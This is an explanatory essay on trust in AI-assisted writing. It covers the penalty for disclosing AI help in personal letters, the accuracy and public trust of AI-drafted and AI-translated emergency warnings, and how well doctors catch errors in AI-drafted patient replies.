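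The paradox is weaker than it sounds. The general question was about AI help, and participants who read that JT had used AI to help with a work email did trust JT about as much as those who read that JT had worked alone. Participants' prediction was wrong for the social media post, where AI help lowered trust in JT by 0.8 points. Trust fell most when AI had written the whole text without JT's oversight, which the general question didn't cover. Sahebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions with reactions to a particular text, and didn't test it directly.

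Someone can want a fact disclosed and then hold it against the person who discloses it without being inconsistent. A person buying a used car wants to know whether it has been in a crash because she would pay less for it if it had. It is harder to explain why readers predict their own reactions so badly. If a sender asked them in advance whether they would mind AI help with a personal post, they would say no, and the sender might regret believing them.

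PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* reports that people judge open AI use more favorably than secret use when they compare the two directly, so they do seem to give some credit for honesty. But in most experiments and most friendships, people don't make that comparison. Kia would see only that Jamie had used ChatGPT, and might not consider that Jamie could have kept quiet about it.

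### When silence pays

Suppose a sender has let a chatbot write an entire letter and is deciding whether to say so. On Zhu and Molnar's scale, the sender will score 0.43 by keeping quiet, if nobody finds out, and −0.94 by disclosing it, a difference of 1.37. Let *x* be the further cost of exposure compared with disclosure, and *q* the chance of exposure. The average score for keeping quiet is then

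$$0.43 - q\,(1.37 + x)$$

and this is better than −0.94 as long as

$$q < \frac{1.37}{1.37 + x}$$

The value of *x* has to be assumed. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, but they studied other settings, so their results can't be converted to this scale. Silence is better for the sender's reputation if the chance of exposure is below 58 percent when *x* is 1, or below 31 percent when *x* is 3. Recipients who aren't warned hardly suspect AI at all, so the real chance of exposure for a single letter is probably well below either figure.

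This is a calculation about reputation, not a moral argument. By the same reasoning, an unfaithful husband with a trusting wife should say nothing.

Even as advice for the selfish it has limits. Someone who regularly has a chatbot write to the same friend takes the risk again with every letter. If each letter has a 5 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of seventeen does is

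$$1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 58\%$$

and the friend will then have doubts about the other sixteen. A rating scale also can't register the end of a friendship. For a close friend or a spouse, *x* could be far larger than any number that participants could give to an imaginary Alex.

A sender who used AI only to fix the grammar of a work email also has much less to gain by hiding it than one who had AI write everything. JT lost only 0.15 points of trust by using AI to help with the work email, and individual ratings had a spread of about one point. If 0.15 replaces 1.37 in the formula and *x* is still 1, staying silent is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below 13 percent.

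The calculation also leaves out writing the letter oneself. Readers rated Alex about the same when told that Alex had written every word as when left to assume it, and a sender who has written every word has nothing to hide. The experiment used the same text in each case, whereas a poor writer's own letter might make a worse impression than the chatbot's. But for anyone who can write a decent letter, the main benefit of secretly using AI is the time it saves.

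### Whether the sender ought to tell

The first reason for disclosure is that the recipient may otherwise act on a false belief. Ruth may decide because of Pavel's apology to rely on him for her next hospital appointment. If he knows she is reading it as a sign of how carefully he has thought about Thursday, and he hasn't thought about it at all, he is letting her take a risk she would want to know about. Some of Sahebi and colleagues' participants similarly said that readers need disclosure to judge a text properly, though more mentioned honesty and trust.

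Disclosure also matters to other senders. Molnar worries that people who use AI in secret get the benefits with almost no risk, while those who admit it suffer, and those who can't or won't use it look less articulate than both. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, are concerned with chatbots that take over parts of a conversation without any clear signal that someone has delegated them. If such signals became common, people could keep trusting letters that came without one.

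But a duty to disclose would fall hardest on people who need the help. Sahebi and Formosa have argued elsewhere that an indiscriminate AI penalty can amount to epistemic injustice, meaning that it unfairly lowers a person's standing as someone who knows things, for example when that person writes in a second language. They also warn that anyone could discredit an opponent with a groundless accusation of AI writing. A dyslexic man who mentions AI in every letter may also have to keep revealing his dyslexia, which he is entitled to keep private.

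This objection is strongest when the reader is meant to weigh an argument or information. JT's case for remote work doesn't get worse when AI tidies the sentences. The objection is weaker for condolences, because a widow who gives less weight to a chatbot's paragraph may be judging the evidence correctly, which does the sender no injustice.

A disclosure can also mislead. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, which found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that AI had produced them with no human involvement. If Pavel adds "written with AI" to an apology that he composed in Czech and had translated, Ruth may think that he only asked an AI to write an apology. Her belief would then be less accurate than if he had said nothing.

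Whether a sender should disclose a computer's help seems to depend on what the recipient would otherwise get wrong, and whether it matters to her. Pavel doesn't have to mention a spelling check, since Ruth's opinion of him doesn't depend on his spelling. If he used a translator, he would do better to say exactly what happened: "I wrote this in Czech and a computer translated it." This is true and tells her that the thoughts are his. If he gave the computer only a bare request for an apology, admitting it would correct her false belief but leave her without the apology she thought she had. He would do better to work out what he did to her and write again.

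Lee proposes a similar division. A sender who only had AI polish a draft has little need to mention it, while one who decided what to apologise for and had AI help with the wording shouldn't hide it if asked. A message that AI wrote from only a description of the situation is better not sent. Lee presents these as untested working principles. The rule about being asked is probably the easiest to agree on, because a sender who says nothing may only be failing to correct a false impression, but one who answers "no, I wrote it all myself" is lying.

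### Whether the penalty will fade

Nobody now doubts an apology because its writer used a spellchecker, and some of Sahebi and colleagues' participants thought AI help was already so common that mentioning it would soon be pointless. Several results suggest the penalty could shrink. It is a little smaller among people who use AI often. Lee notes that Schilke and Reimann found the same among people who think well of technology. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that managers trusted employees less for completing a task with AI, unless company policy explicitly encouraged using it. Lee also mentions a review of 47 studies of AI and news, in which the ten that isolated the effect of disclosure didn't consistently find a loss of trust.

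None of this measures change over time. People who use AI every day may have minded it less to begin with, so their tolerance doesn't show that others will come to share it. Sahebi and colleagues found that controlling for participants' experience with AI did not change their main results. Of the studies here, Zhu and Molnar's pair of experiments comes closest to measuring change over time, and the penalty was still there after seven months. For apologies, Glikson and Asscher reported a penalty in early 2023 and Cao and Li reported one in late 2026, but their methods differ too much to tell whether it has grown or shrunk.

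The result about company policy may be the most useful for predicting what will happen. It suggests that the penalty at work depends partly on whether people think AI use is allowed, which an employer can settle with a memo. AI help also did JT almost no harm in a work email, so the penalty for routine business messages will quite likely fade. Friends have no such policy, so they would have to develop a shared understanding of what an AI-assisted letter means, as people did with greeting cards. Even then, readers would have reason to give less weight to words that took no thought.

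The penalty is the gap between two scores, 0.39 for the known human writer and −0.94 for the known AI user. It could close because readers came to think better of AI users or, less welcome, because they stopped giving people credit for writing their own letters, no longer believing that anyone did. There is a hint of the second possibility in Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb experiments, where participants mistrusted the AI-written profiles only when they thought there were human ones to compare them with. Molnar expects that readers may come to rely less on writing altogether, and advises anyone who wants to seem heartfelt to phone or to say it in person.

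To find out which is happening, researchers could repeat Zhu and Molnar's first experiment every year with the same emails and new participants. They would need to compare the original seven-point ratings, because adjusting the scores to the same average each year would hide a general decline. If the ratings for Alex's unaided email stayed at their 2024 level while those for the chatbot's email rose, people would be getting used to AI. If the ratings for the unaided email fell to the level of the others, disclosing AI would no longer put senders at a disadvantage, but they would also gain nothing by writing a letter themselves.

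## Emergency warnings: accuracy and public trust

A flood alert written by AI may be wrong, or people who know that AI wrote it may hesitate when they should be leaving. These risks differ from those of AI-written apologies and condolences, where readers care about the sender's feelings.

### What a good warning contains

Jeannette Sutton and her colleagues have done much of the research on how to word American phone alerts. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) lists five things a warning should contain: its source, the hazard and what it can do to people, the place, the time, and the action that will protect them. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which authorities send to mobile phones in a chosen area, have a short form of 90 characters and a longer one of 360, so a writer who adds a phrase often has to cut another.

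People seldom act as soon as they receive an alert. In the model Sutton uses, they have to understand the message, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. Meanwhile they do what researchers call milling, which means looking for confirmation, perhaps by ringing a neighbour or checking the news. They also have to look up any details the alert leaves out.

Human writers leave a lot out of emergency alerts. Sutton reports that 98 percent of phone alerts about missing and endangered people lacked something crucial, such as who was missing, where to look or what to do if they found the person. Many used terms like "AMBER Alert" on the assumption that the public knew what to do. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) similarly reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and omit information.

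Sutton's team tested whether fuller alerts work better. They showed 973 people in New York City an alert about one of five hazards, such as a blackout or a chemical release, in one of three versions. An incomplete alert about a police incident told people to stay inside and lock their doors, but didn't say who had sent it or which streets it covered. The version built from standard phrases improved people's understanding, their belief that something serious was happening and their confidence that they could protect themselves. It didn't affect their decision about what to do or whether they thought the alert applied to them. The standard phrases also did better when the team repeated the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities. But both experiments used imaginary emergencies, so nobody had to act on an alert.

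*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2024) describes the effects of 48 hazards and offers 112 statements about protective action. An office can use these to prepare templates long before an emergency, then fill in the place and time. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an AI draft with a completed template rather than with a message that a tired official writes from scratch.

### Rewriting a bad alert

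*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example of a poor alert from a simulated county in Missouri, where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. At roughly 370 characters, the alert is slightly too long even for the longer phone format, and much of it consists of terms that only emergency managers would know.

| Original wording | Trouble for residents | Replacement |
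|---|---|---|
| "RCEMA" | Few people know the agency by its initials | Riverside County Emergency Management |
| "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT", "Anhydrous Ammonia (NH3)" | Neither term explains what the gas does | TOXIC GAS, which can burn the eyes and lungs or kill |
| "ERZ established for sectors 7A & 7B" | Residents don't know the sectors | The two main roads that bound the area |
| "initiate SIP protocols" | "SIP" means "shelter in place" | GO INSIDE NOW, with details |
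| "Monitor EAS" | Another set of initials, for the broadcast alert system | Listen to local radio |

With Sutton's advice, the alert might become:

> Riverside County Emergency Management, 8:15 AM: TOXIC GAS is leaking from a derailed train. It can burn your eyes and lungs or kill you. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, GO INSIDE NOW. Shut doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. DO NOT DRIVE AWAY. Stay inside until we say it is safe. Listen to local radio for updates.

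This version is 354 characters long and much easier to follow, but it changes the content. It adds advice about fans and air conditioning, which is a guess at what sheltering from this gas involves, and someone who knows the chemical should confirm it. The original also said that the danger zone was "generally" north of one road and west of the other. The rewrite drops that word, so a family just south of Highway 54 might wrongly conclude that they are safe. A chatbot asked to make the alert clearer could easily make the same kind of change, and the smoother text would make it harder to notice.

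The short format forces harder choices:

> Riverside County: TOXIC GAS north of Hwy 54, west of I-49. GO INSIDE NOW. Shut windows.

That message is 87 characters long. It leaves out the time and the order not to drive, so some frightened families will probably get into their cars.

### Drafts from a chatbot

Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings* describes a test in which the consultancy's staff used a publicly available chatbot to write alerts. They gave it advice from *The Warning Lexicon*, federal alert guidelines, and hazard data for St. Mary's County, Maryland, then entered brief notes like those an official might write in a hurry. The chatbot produced complete alerts within seconds and kept to the character limits. When staff requested a volcano alert, its reply questioned whether Maryland could need one.

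Guidehouse sells technology and advice to governments, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. It doesn't report how many alerts it tested or the error rate for the English drafts, and it didn't have officials write the same alerts for comparison. It also mainly tested wording. If an official tells the chatbot that the shelter is at the high school, the chatbot will write a clear alert that sends people there, even if the school is flooded. The volcano mistake was easy to catch because Maryland has no volcanoes, but an alert that sends people over a closed bridge would look as plausible as a correct one.

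Researchers have also trained models specifically to write warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose and compares the models' output with good reference messages. Including earlier messages from the same emergency improved training, probably because a second alert has to follow on from the first. Adding instructions from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, didn't help. But some of the scores measured overlap with the reference wording, so a draft that named the wrong bridge could still score very well if every other word matched.

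Today's models write far better than those available when Guidehouse ran its test, but better writing doesn't help if they lack the facts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a preparedness assistant built on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. When the assistant couldn't see the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers implied that conditions were calm. Instructing it to admit that it couldn't see them didn't help, as 31 answers then implied calm conditions. When it could see the alerts, none of its answers gave false reassurance.

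With access to alert data but only a neutral prompt, the assistant still raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was active. With the working system's prompt, it raised none. One rater judged all the answers in the alert cases, so another might have counted somewhat differently, but the gaps are large. The assistant answers questions from households and doesn't draft official alerts, but a drafting tool would depend on the same data, and Fadurudeen also found that the system had taken in some of the Weather Service's test messages as real alerts.

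### Translation

Translation is probably the strongest case for using AI in emergency warnings, because the alternative is often a late warning or one that the household can't read. About 68.8 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, although many of them also read English well. Bilingual forecasters used to translate Weather Service products on top of their normal duties. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Weather Service and the company LILT trained an AI system to help them. In a pilot at the San Juan office in Puerto Rico, the system greatly reduced the time forecasters needed to translate two hurricane products into Spanish.

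| Product | Before the system | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public advisory on a tropical cyclone | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

Much of the saving came from reusing translations. Once people had approved the translation of a sentence, the system used it whenever that sentence came up again, so the forecasters could concentrate on new sentences.

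LILT's accuracy score for both products rose from an estimated 65 percent before training to 95 percent in 2022 and 99 percent in 2023. The score measures how closely the model's predicted words match the ones a human translator settles on, so LILT can calculate it only while a person is editing. The Weather Service can use a fully automatic mode for urgent warnings, which produces no such score, so the 99 percent figure is not the share of automatic warnings that are correct.

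The Weather Service therefore has to check automatic translations in another way. A separate model translates each one back into English, and software measures how close the result is to the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish translation matched a human translator's exactly and came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The French one used a word for "forecast" that the human translator had avoided, and came back as "Tropical weather forecast". The Spanish scored 0.72 out of 1 and the French 0.94 on COMET, which is meant to compare meanings. Both scored badly on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases.

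The example was chosen to illustrate the scores, and BLEU especially works poorly on short phrases. Even so, an officer who knew neither language and relied on COMET would have had more doubts about the Spanish, which was perfect. Back-translation is still useful for finding sentences that a bilingual person should check, but it can't replace that person. The study, which Weather Service and LILT staff helped write, doesn't report how often automatic warnings contain a serious error.

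Human translations also had flaws. When LILT's linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences from the San Juan office's archive, they removed more than 9,000 inconsistent phrasings, outdated terms and similar problems, many of them caused by small human mistakes. The office had also been translating "thunderstorm" as *tronada*, which Cuban and Mexican readers didn't recognise. The new system uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

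The public translations carry a disclaimer that they may contain errors or omissions and that the English text is the authorised version. The disclaimer is honest but offers little help to the people who most need the translation. Omissions are a particular problem because the remaining text can still read well. A household that gets "go to the school" without "if the bridge is open" has no reason to suspect an omission.

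### Four kinds of mistake

AI has already contributed to several false or garbled public messages. The mistakes had different causes, so different people could have caught them.

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in an Alabama county asked a chatbot for a graphic to make people take the local risk seriously. It was meant to show where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might strike. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, told Bittle that the AI "did what he wanted it to do" but that the graphic was meteorologically inaccurate. County emergency managers usually aren't meteorologists, and a professional-looking picture would have given this one little reason to doubt it.

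The Weather Service has made a similar mistake itself. In January 2026 its Missoula office posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that included the towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", which don't exist. The agency confirmed to the *Washington Post* that a local office had used AI to make the base map (Mellen, *'Whata Bod'*). The office deleted the Saturday forecast the following Monday, the day the newspaper got in touch. Nothing suggests that the wind forecast was wrong, but people couldn't look up their own town if the map had garbled its name.

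In 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted about Hurricane Beryl in correct Spanish, but Facebook's automatic English translation rendered the Spanish term for storm surge as "cyclonic dizziness". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues suspect that Facebook hadn't trained its translator on weather terms. More checking at the Hurricane Center would not have prevented the error, because it arose after the post was published.

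Several private apps use AI to turn police and fire radio into notifications, and some of these notifications have reported training exercises as real emergencies. One in Texas in July 2026 reported an officer shooting (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). Another, in January, told people near Frederick, Colorado, about a commercial fire downtown (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, 2026, *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*).

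In December 2025 the app CrimeRadar falsely reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. Police said it had transcribed radio traffic from other jurisdictions, according to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). The app also set off a school-shooting scare when it mistranscribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". The company apologised in a statement included in Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids*. These alerts may have been well written, but someone needed to check them with the dispatcher.

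| Kind of fault | Example | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "SIP protocols" in the ammonia alert | Almost any resident |
| Facts | The Isaias graphic, the Idaho towns | A meteorologist, or anyone with a map |
| Translation | "Cyclonic dizziness" | Someone who reads both languages |
| Source data | The Waco training exercise | The dispatcher or the police |

Better language models should remove most wording errors and many translation errors. But they can't identify the shooting on the radio as a drill from a transcript alone, unless somebody says it is one.

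News stories seldom cover the alerts that went well, so these incidents don't show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. People have also made worse ones, such as Hawaii's false alert in 2018, when the emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming missile. Clearer wording would not have helped, because there was no missile. With AI, however, an official who knows little about the subject can produce something that looks expert, and may then trust it because it is polished. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

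### What people make of an AI warning

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. When both sources gave the same warning, participants' trust and their intention to protect themselves rose further. When the warnings conflicted, participants thought more about how they might regret ignoring the more serious one, which contributed to their tendency to follow it, whether it came from the government or the AI.

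The last result suggests that the public may not simply ignore bad AI alerts. If an app reports a gunman and the police have said nothing, parents may trust the police more and still act on the app, because ignoring a real gunman seems so much worse than reacting to a false alarm. But the experiments present AI and the government as competing sources, so they don't show how people would respond to a warning that a county's AI drafted and the county issued under its own name. People in countries where trust in government is lower might also respond differently.

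An American experiment comes closer to that situation, although its messages were about health and weren't urgent. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. The posts either had no label or were labelled as made without AI, edited by AI or generated by AI. A fifth group saw unlabelled posts and was told afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

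People found the posts slightly less credible when they carried an AI label, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (*d* of roughly 0.2). Saying "edited" instead of "generated" didn't help. The label did not clearly reduce trust in the CDC itself, but revealing the AI use late left that trust about half a point lower than an honest label did. A health agency therefore has a stronger reason to disclose its AI use than Alex had with the thank-you note in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, because journalists are far more likely to investigate an agency than a friend.

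Long and colleagues also report that people who saw the label learned 17 percent less from the posts. This sounds alarming, but the figure appears to be a fall in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Participants averaged 6.32 right answers out of 8, or 79 percent, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Cutting those odds by 17 percent gives about 3.1 to 1, and

$$\frac{3.1}{3.1 + 1} \approx 76\%$$

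The label therefore lowered people's scores by about a quarter of a question out of eight. If a label on an evacuation alert had the same effect, three more people in every hundred would miss a given fact, which could still matter in a city. But people might well read an evacuation alert more carefully than a post about hearing loss.

In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 people, labelling policy messages as AI-generated didn't change how persuasive they were. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message, whoever wrote it. People who get a flood alert have to decide whether to believe in a danger they can't yet see, so its source ought to matter more. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by putting the same labels on both kinds of message.

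Text written by AI may also affect people differently from text that is only labelled as AI-written. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI-written advertisements caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. People often found the AI-written ones more credible. More concern may be useful if it gets people to prepare. However, the advertisements used different words, and their audiences may also have differed because Facebook's system helps decide who sees each advertisement.

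Long and colleagues' results seem to contradict Cheng's surveys, perhaps because the CDC labels mentioned the AI but not human oversight. But phone alerts have little room for an explanation. "This message was generated by AI." uses 33 characters, which is 9 percent of the longer format and more than a third of the 90-character one. Adding that the duty officer checked the message would leave little room for the warning in the shorter format.

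### Hesitation against delay

No experiment here measured how long people waited before they acted. Distrust of a label could plausibly lengthen the milling that Sutton describes, while faster drafting gives everyone more time to begin with. A household gets out in time if

$$D + H + E < L$$

where *D* is the time the office takes to write and send the alert, *H* is how long the household hesitates, *E* is how long it needs to leave, and *L* is the time between the office learning of the flood and the water arriving.

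Suppose the water will arrive in 30 minutes and a household needs 15 to leave. If an officer takes 10 minutes to write the alert, the household can hesitate for up to 5 minutes. If an AI drafts it in 2 minutes and the officer checks it in 2 more, the household can hesitate for up to 11. The AI-written alert would then be worse only for people whom the AI label delayed by more than 6 minutes. A small effect on credibility seems unlikely to delay people that long, but it could if someone decides to ring three relatives before leaving.

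AI's speed advantage nearly disappears if the office has a good template. An officer who can fill one in and send it in 4 minutes gives households just as much time, and the alert needs no AI label and is less likely to name a road that doesn't exist. AI should help more when no template covers the emergency or when a county needs the same alert in five languages. In the San Juan pilot, AI saved more than half an hour on Spanish hurricane advisories, though hurricanes usually give more notice than flash floods.

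Drafting may not be the main cause of delay. Guidehouse cites a 2024 news report that New York City officials sent alerts about an earthquake nearly 25 minutes late. A 360-character message should not take that long to write. If officials spent most of the time deciding whether to send an alert or finding someone who could approve it, a chatbot would have saved very little time.

Past mistakes could make people hesitate more than any label saying that AI wrote the warning. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, Nautilus reports. Becker, a resident, says that if it sounded now she would probably panic and then wait to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she says. If an office sends alerts two minutes sooner but gets more of them wrong, people could hesitate for more than two minutes at the next one.

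Quickly correcting a false warning may limit the damage. Sutton reports experiments in which an all-clear message raised people's opinion of the organisation that sent it, and a complete all-clear message made it easier for them to decide what to do. But those messages said that a real threat had ended. Admitting that there was never a threat is harder, and people may respond less favourably.

### What a live trial would measure

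The first stage of a trial could keep the AI's drafts private, because randomly sending some households a worse warning during a real flood would be indefensible. Whenever an emergency office wrote an alert, an AI would write one from the same information, but only the official's version would go out. Independent reviewers would later compare both versions with what happened, without knowing which one the AI wrote.

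They would record how many minutes each draft took, including checking, and whether it had the right source, hazard, place, time and action. They would count serious errors separately, because averaging a missing web address with directions over a flooded bridge would be meaningless. Bilingual reviewers would need to do the same for each translation, since a good Spanish version doesn't show that the Vietnamese one is good.

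The trial would have to include many alerts. An office can send one alert to 50,000 phones, but if the road is wrong, it has made one mistake and not 50,000. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a serious error rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.015 \times 0.985}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

alerts of each kind, where 0.015 is the average of the two rates. They might need somewhat fewer because both drafts would cover the same emergencies. A single county would still take far too long to produce them, so a state would have to run the trial, or researchers could replay old emergencies as Fadurudeen did with weather alerts.

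A second stage could test the label on planned drills and minor alerts, such as a road closure. Neighbours talk to each other, so the researchers should randomise whole districts, sending the same text to all of them but adding an AI label in only half. They would measure how soon drivers began to avoid the road and how many people rang the office to ask if the message was genuine. They should also track how people in the same districts respond to the next alert after an error, whether the mistake was made by an AI or an official. If people forgive a wrong shelter address less readily when it came from an AI, a lower error rate alone won't be enough to keep their trust.

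### What agencies let AI do

American agencies have gone furthest with translation. The National Hurricane Center has officially published AI-translated Spanish versions of several products since the 2025 season, and 30 local Weather Service offices were taking part in the translation programme by June 2025. The system can translate urgent warnings with no person involved, and the translations go on an experimental website with a disclaimer. Getting them onto phones is harder because the Weather Service's systems use an old text standard that can't carry Chinese characters or even some accented letters. The agency sometimes simplifies its Spanish phone alerts to avoid those letters.

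| Task | Current position |
|---|---|
| Translating forecasts and hurricane advisories | In official use for Spanish at the Hurricane Center |
| Translating urgent warnings | Automatic, on an experimental website |
| Making public graphics | The Weather Service doesn't prohibit AI, but says its use in public content is uncommon |
| Drafting local alerts | Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI |

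The rule in the last row may have little effect. Bittle reports that Myers and most other experts in emergency management think staff in state and local disaster departments already use generative AI widely, and that hundreds of companies are selling AI tools to those departments. Snair and colleagues say that emergency managers are often sceptical at first but become much more willing to use it once they have tried it. Staff who use a chatbot against the rules have a reason not to tell the colleague who checks the alert, and a colleague who hasn't been told won't know to look for an invented town.

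## Whether human review keeps anyone answerable

On the accountability view, a county may let an AI draft its flood alerts if an officer authorized to issue them checks each draft and adopts it. This protects households only if the officer notices when a draft is wrong. The best measurements of whether people notice come from medicine. Many American patients send their doctors questions through a secure website called a patient portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

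### Four faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed in order to catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medicine name | A close reading |
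| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current advice |
| No alarm about signs of a possible blood clot | A fresh look at the patient's symptoms |
| A child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug | A fresh look at the child's symptoms |

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed a child's emergency. Afterwards, 90 percent said the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent thought they were safe to use.

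For each error, seven to nine doctors sent the faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft and left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the draft's substance.

The accountability view relies on the doctor's approval as a sign that a competent person has checked the message. In the simulation it was a poor sign, because 19 of the 20 doctors approved at least one reply that they would presumably not have defended if someone had pointed out the error. The simulation doesn't show that AI made these doctors worse, since nobody wrote replies from scratch for comparison, and a tired doctor might have missed the child's emergency without a draft. The patients were also imaginary, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual.

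### Why good drafts get less checking

Automation bias often starts from the reasonable inference that if a tool has been right fifty times, it will probably be right the next time. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues as suggesting that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

In a real clinic, errors may be much rarer than four in 18. Suppose one draft in 200 has a serious error and a careful check takes an extra 30 seconds. A doctor who catches every error then spends 100 minutes checking for each one she finds, and on most days she finds none. Some rare errors matter a lot. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to portal messages from teenagers and their parents, and volunteered confidential information in fewer than 1 percent of cases. A doctor who has just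 approved ninety good replies has little reason to expect that the next one will tell a mother what her daughter said in private.

Speed adds to the problem because the draft is on the screen before the doctor has formed an opinion. A doctor answering a worried parent unaided has to ask what is wrong with the child, while one who starts with a sensible paragraph about stomach bugs is more likely to ask whether the paragraph is any good. Fluent prose makes this worse because it has no dropped words or half-finished sentences, which often show that a colleague wrote a draft in haste. These explanations fit what the doctors did, but the simulation didn't vary the drafts' speed or fluency, so it can't show how much either matters.

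Better AI could therefore improve the messages and weaken the review at the same time. If *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error and *m* is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, then

$$\text{share of messages sent with an error} = e \times m$$

Suppose 3 percent of drafts have an error and the reviewer misses two thirds of them. Then 2 percent of patients get a bad reply, and the reviewer catches one error in every 100 drafts. Now suppose a better model makes errors in only 0.5 percent of drafts, and the reviewer relaxes and misses 90 percent. Only 0.45 percent of patients get a bad reply, but the reviewer catches one error in every 2,000 drafts. Someone who judges messages by their results should welcome this change, though on the accountability view there is reason to worry that the doctor's signature now means very little.

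### What patients like and what staff do

Patients can't be expected to catch errors the doctor misses. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a drug's side effects and a scan that might show cancer. A person or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. Some replies had no label, and the others were credited, sometimes falsely, to the clinician or to AI.

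On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's text and felt 0.43 points more cared for. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when the text was labeled as the AI's than when it was labeled as the clinician's. The seriousness of the subject made no clear difference. People also preferred the AI's words and disliked the AI label in condolences, but here the label lowered satisfaction by less than half as much as the text raised it.

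Doctors on the research team had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the survey measured how patients respond to accurate ones. A parent might be just as satisfied with a warm, detailed but wrong reply about a stomach bug. Clinics that judge their review by satisfaction scores could miss the most dangerous failures.

The survey also asked which of five disclosures patients preferred. The most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That is accurate if Dr. T. decided what to tell the patient, but it overstates his role if he only glanced at a finished draft and pressed "send".

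Staff in real clinics have been more selective than the doctors in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used AI-drafted replies only 19.4 percent of the time over ten months. Better instructions to the AI raised the figure from 12 to 20 percent. Using a draft saved about 20 seconds, or 7 percent of the response time, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

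Looking at unused drafts could easily cancel that saving, because the system drafted a reply to every message and about 80 of every 100 messages got no reply. If the 19.4 percent refers to replies, staff used a draft for about four of the other 20, which saved 80 seconds in total. Spending one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would have taken longer than that.

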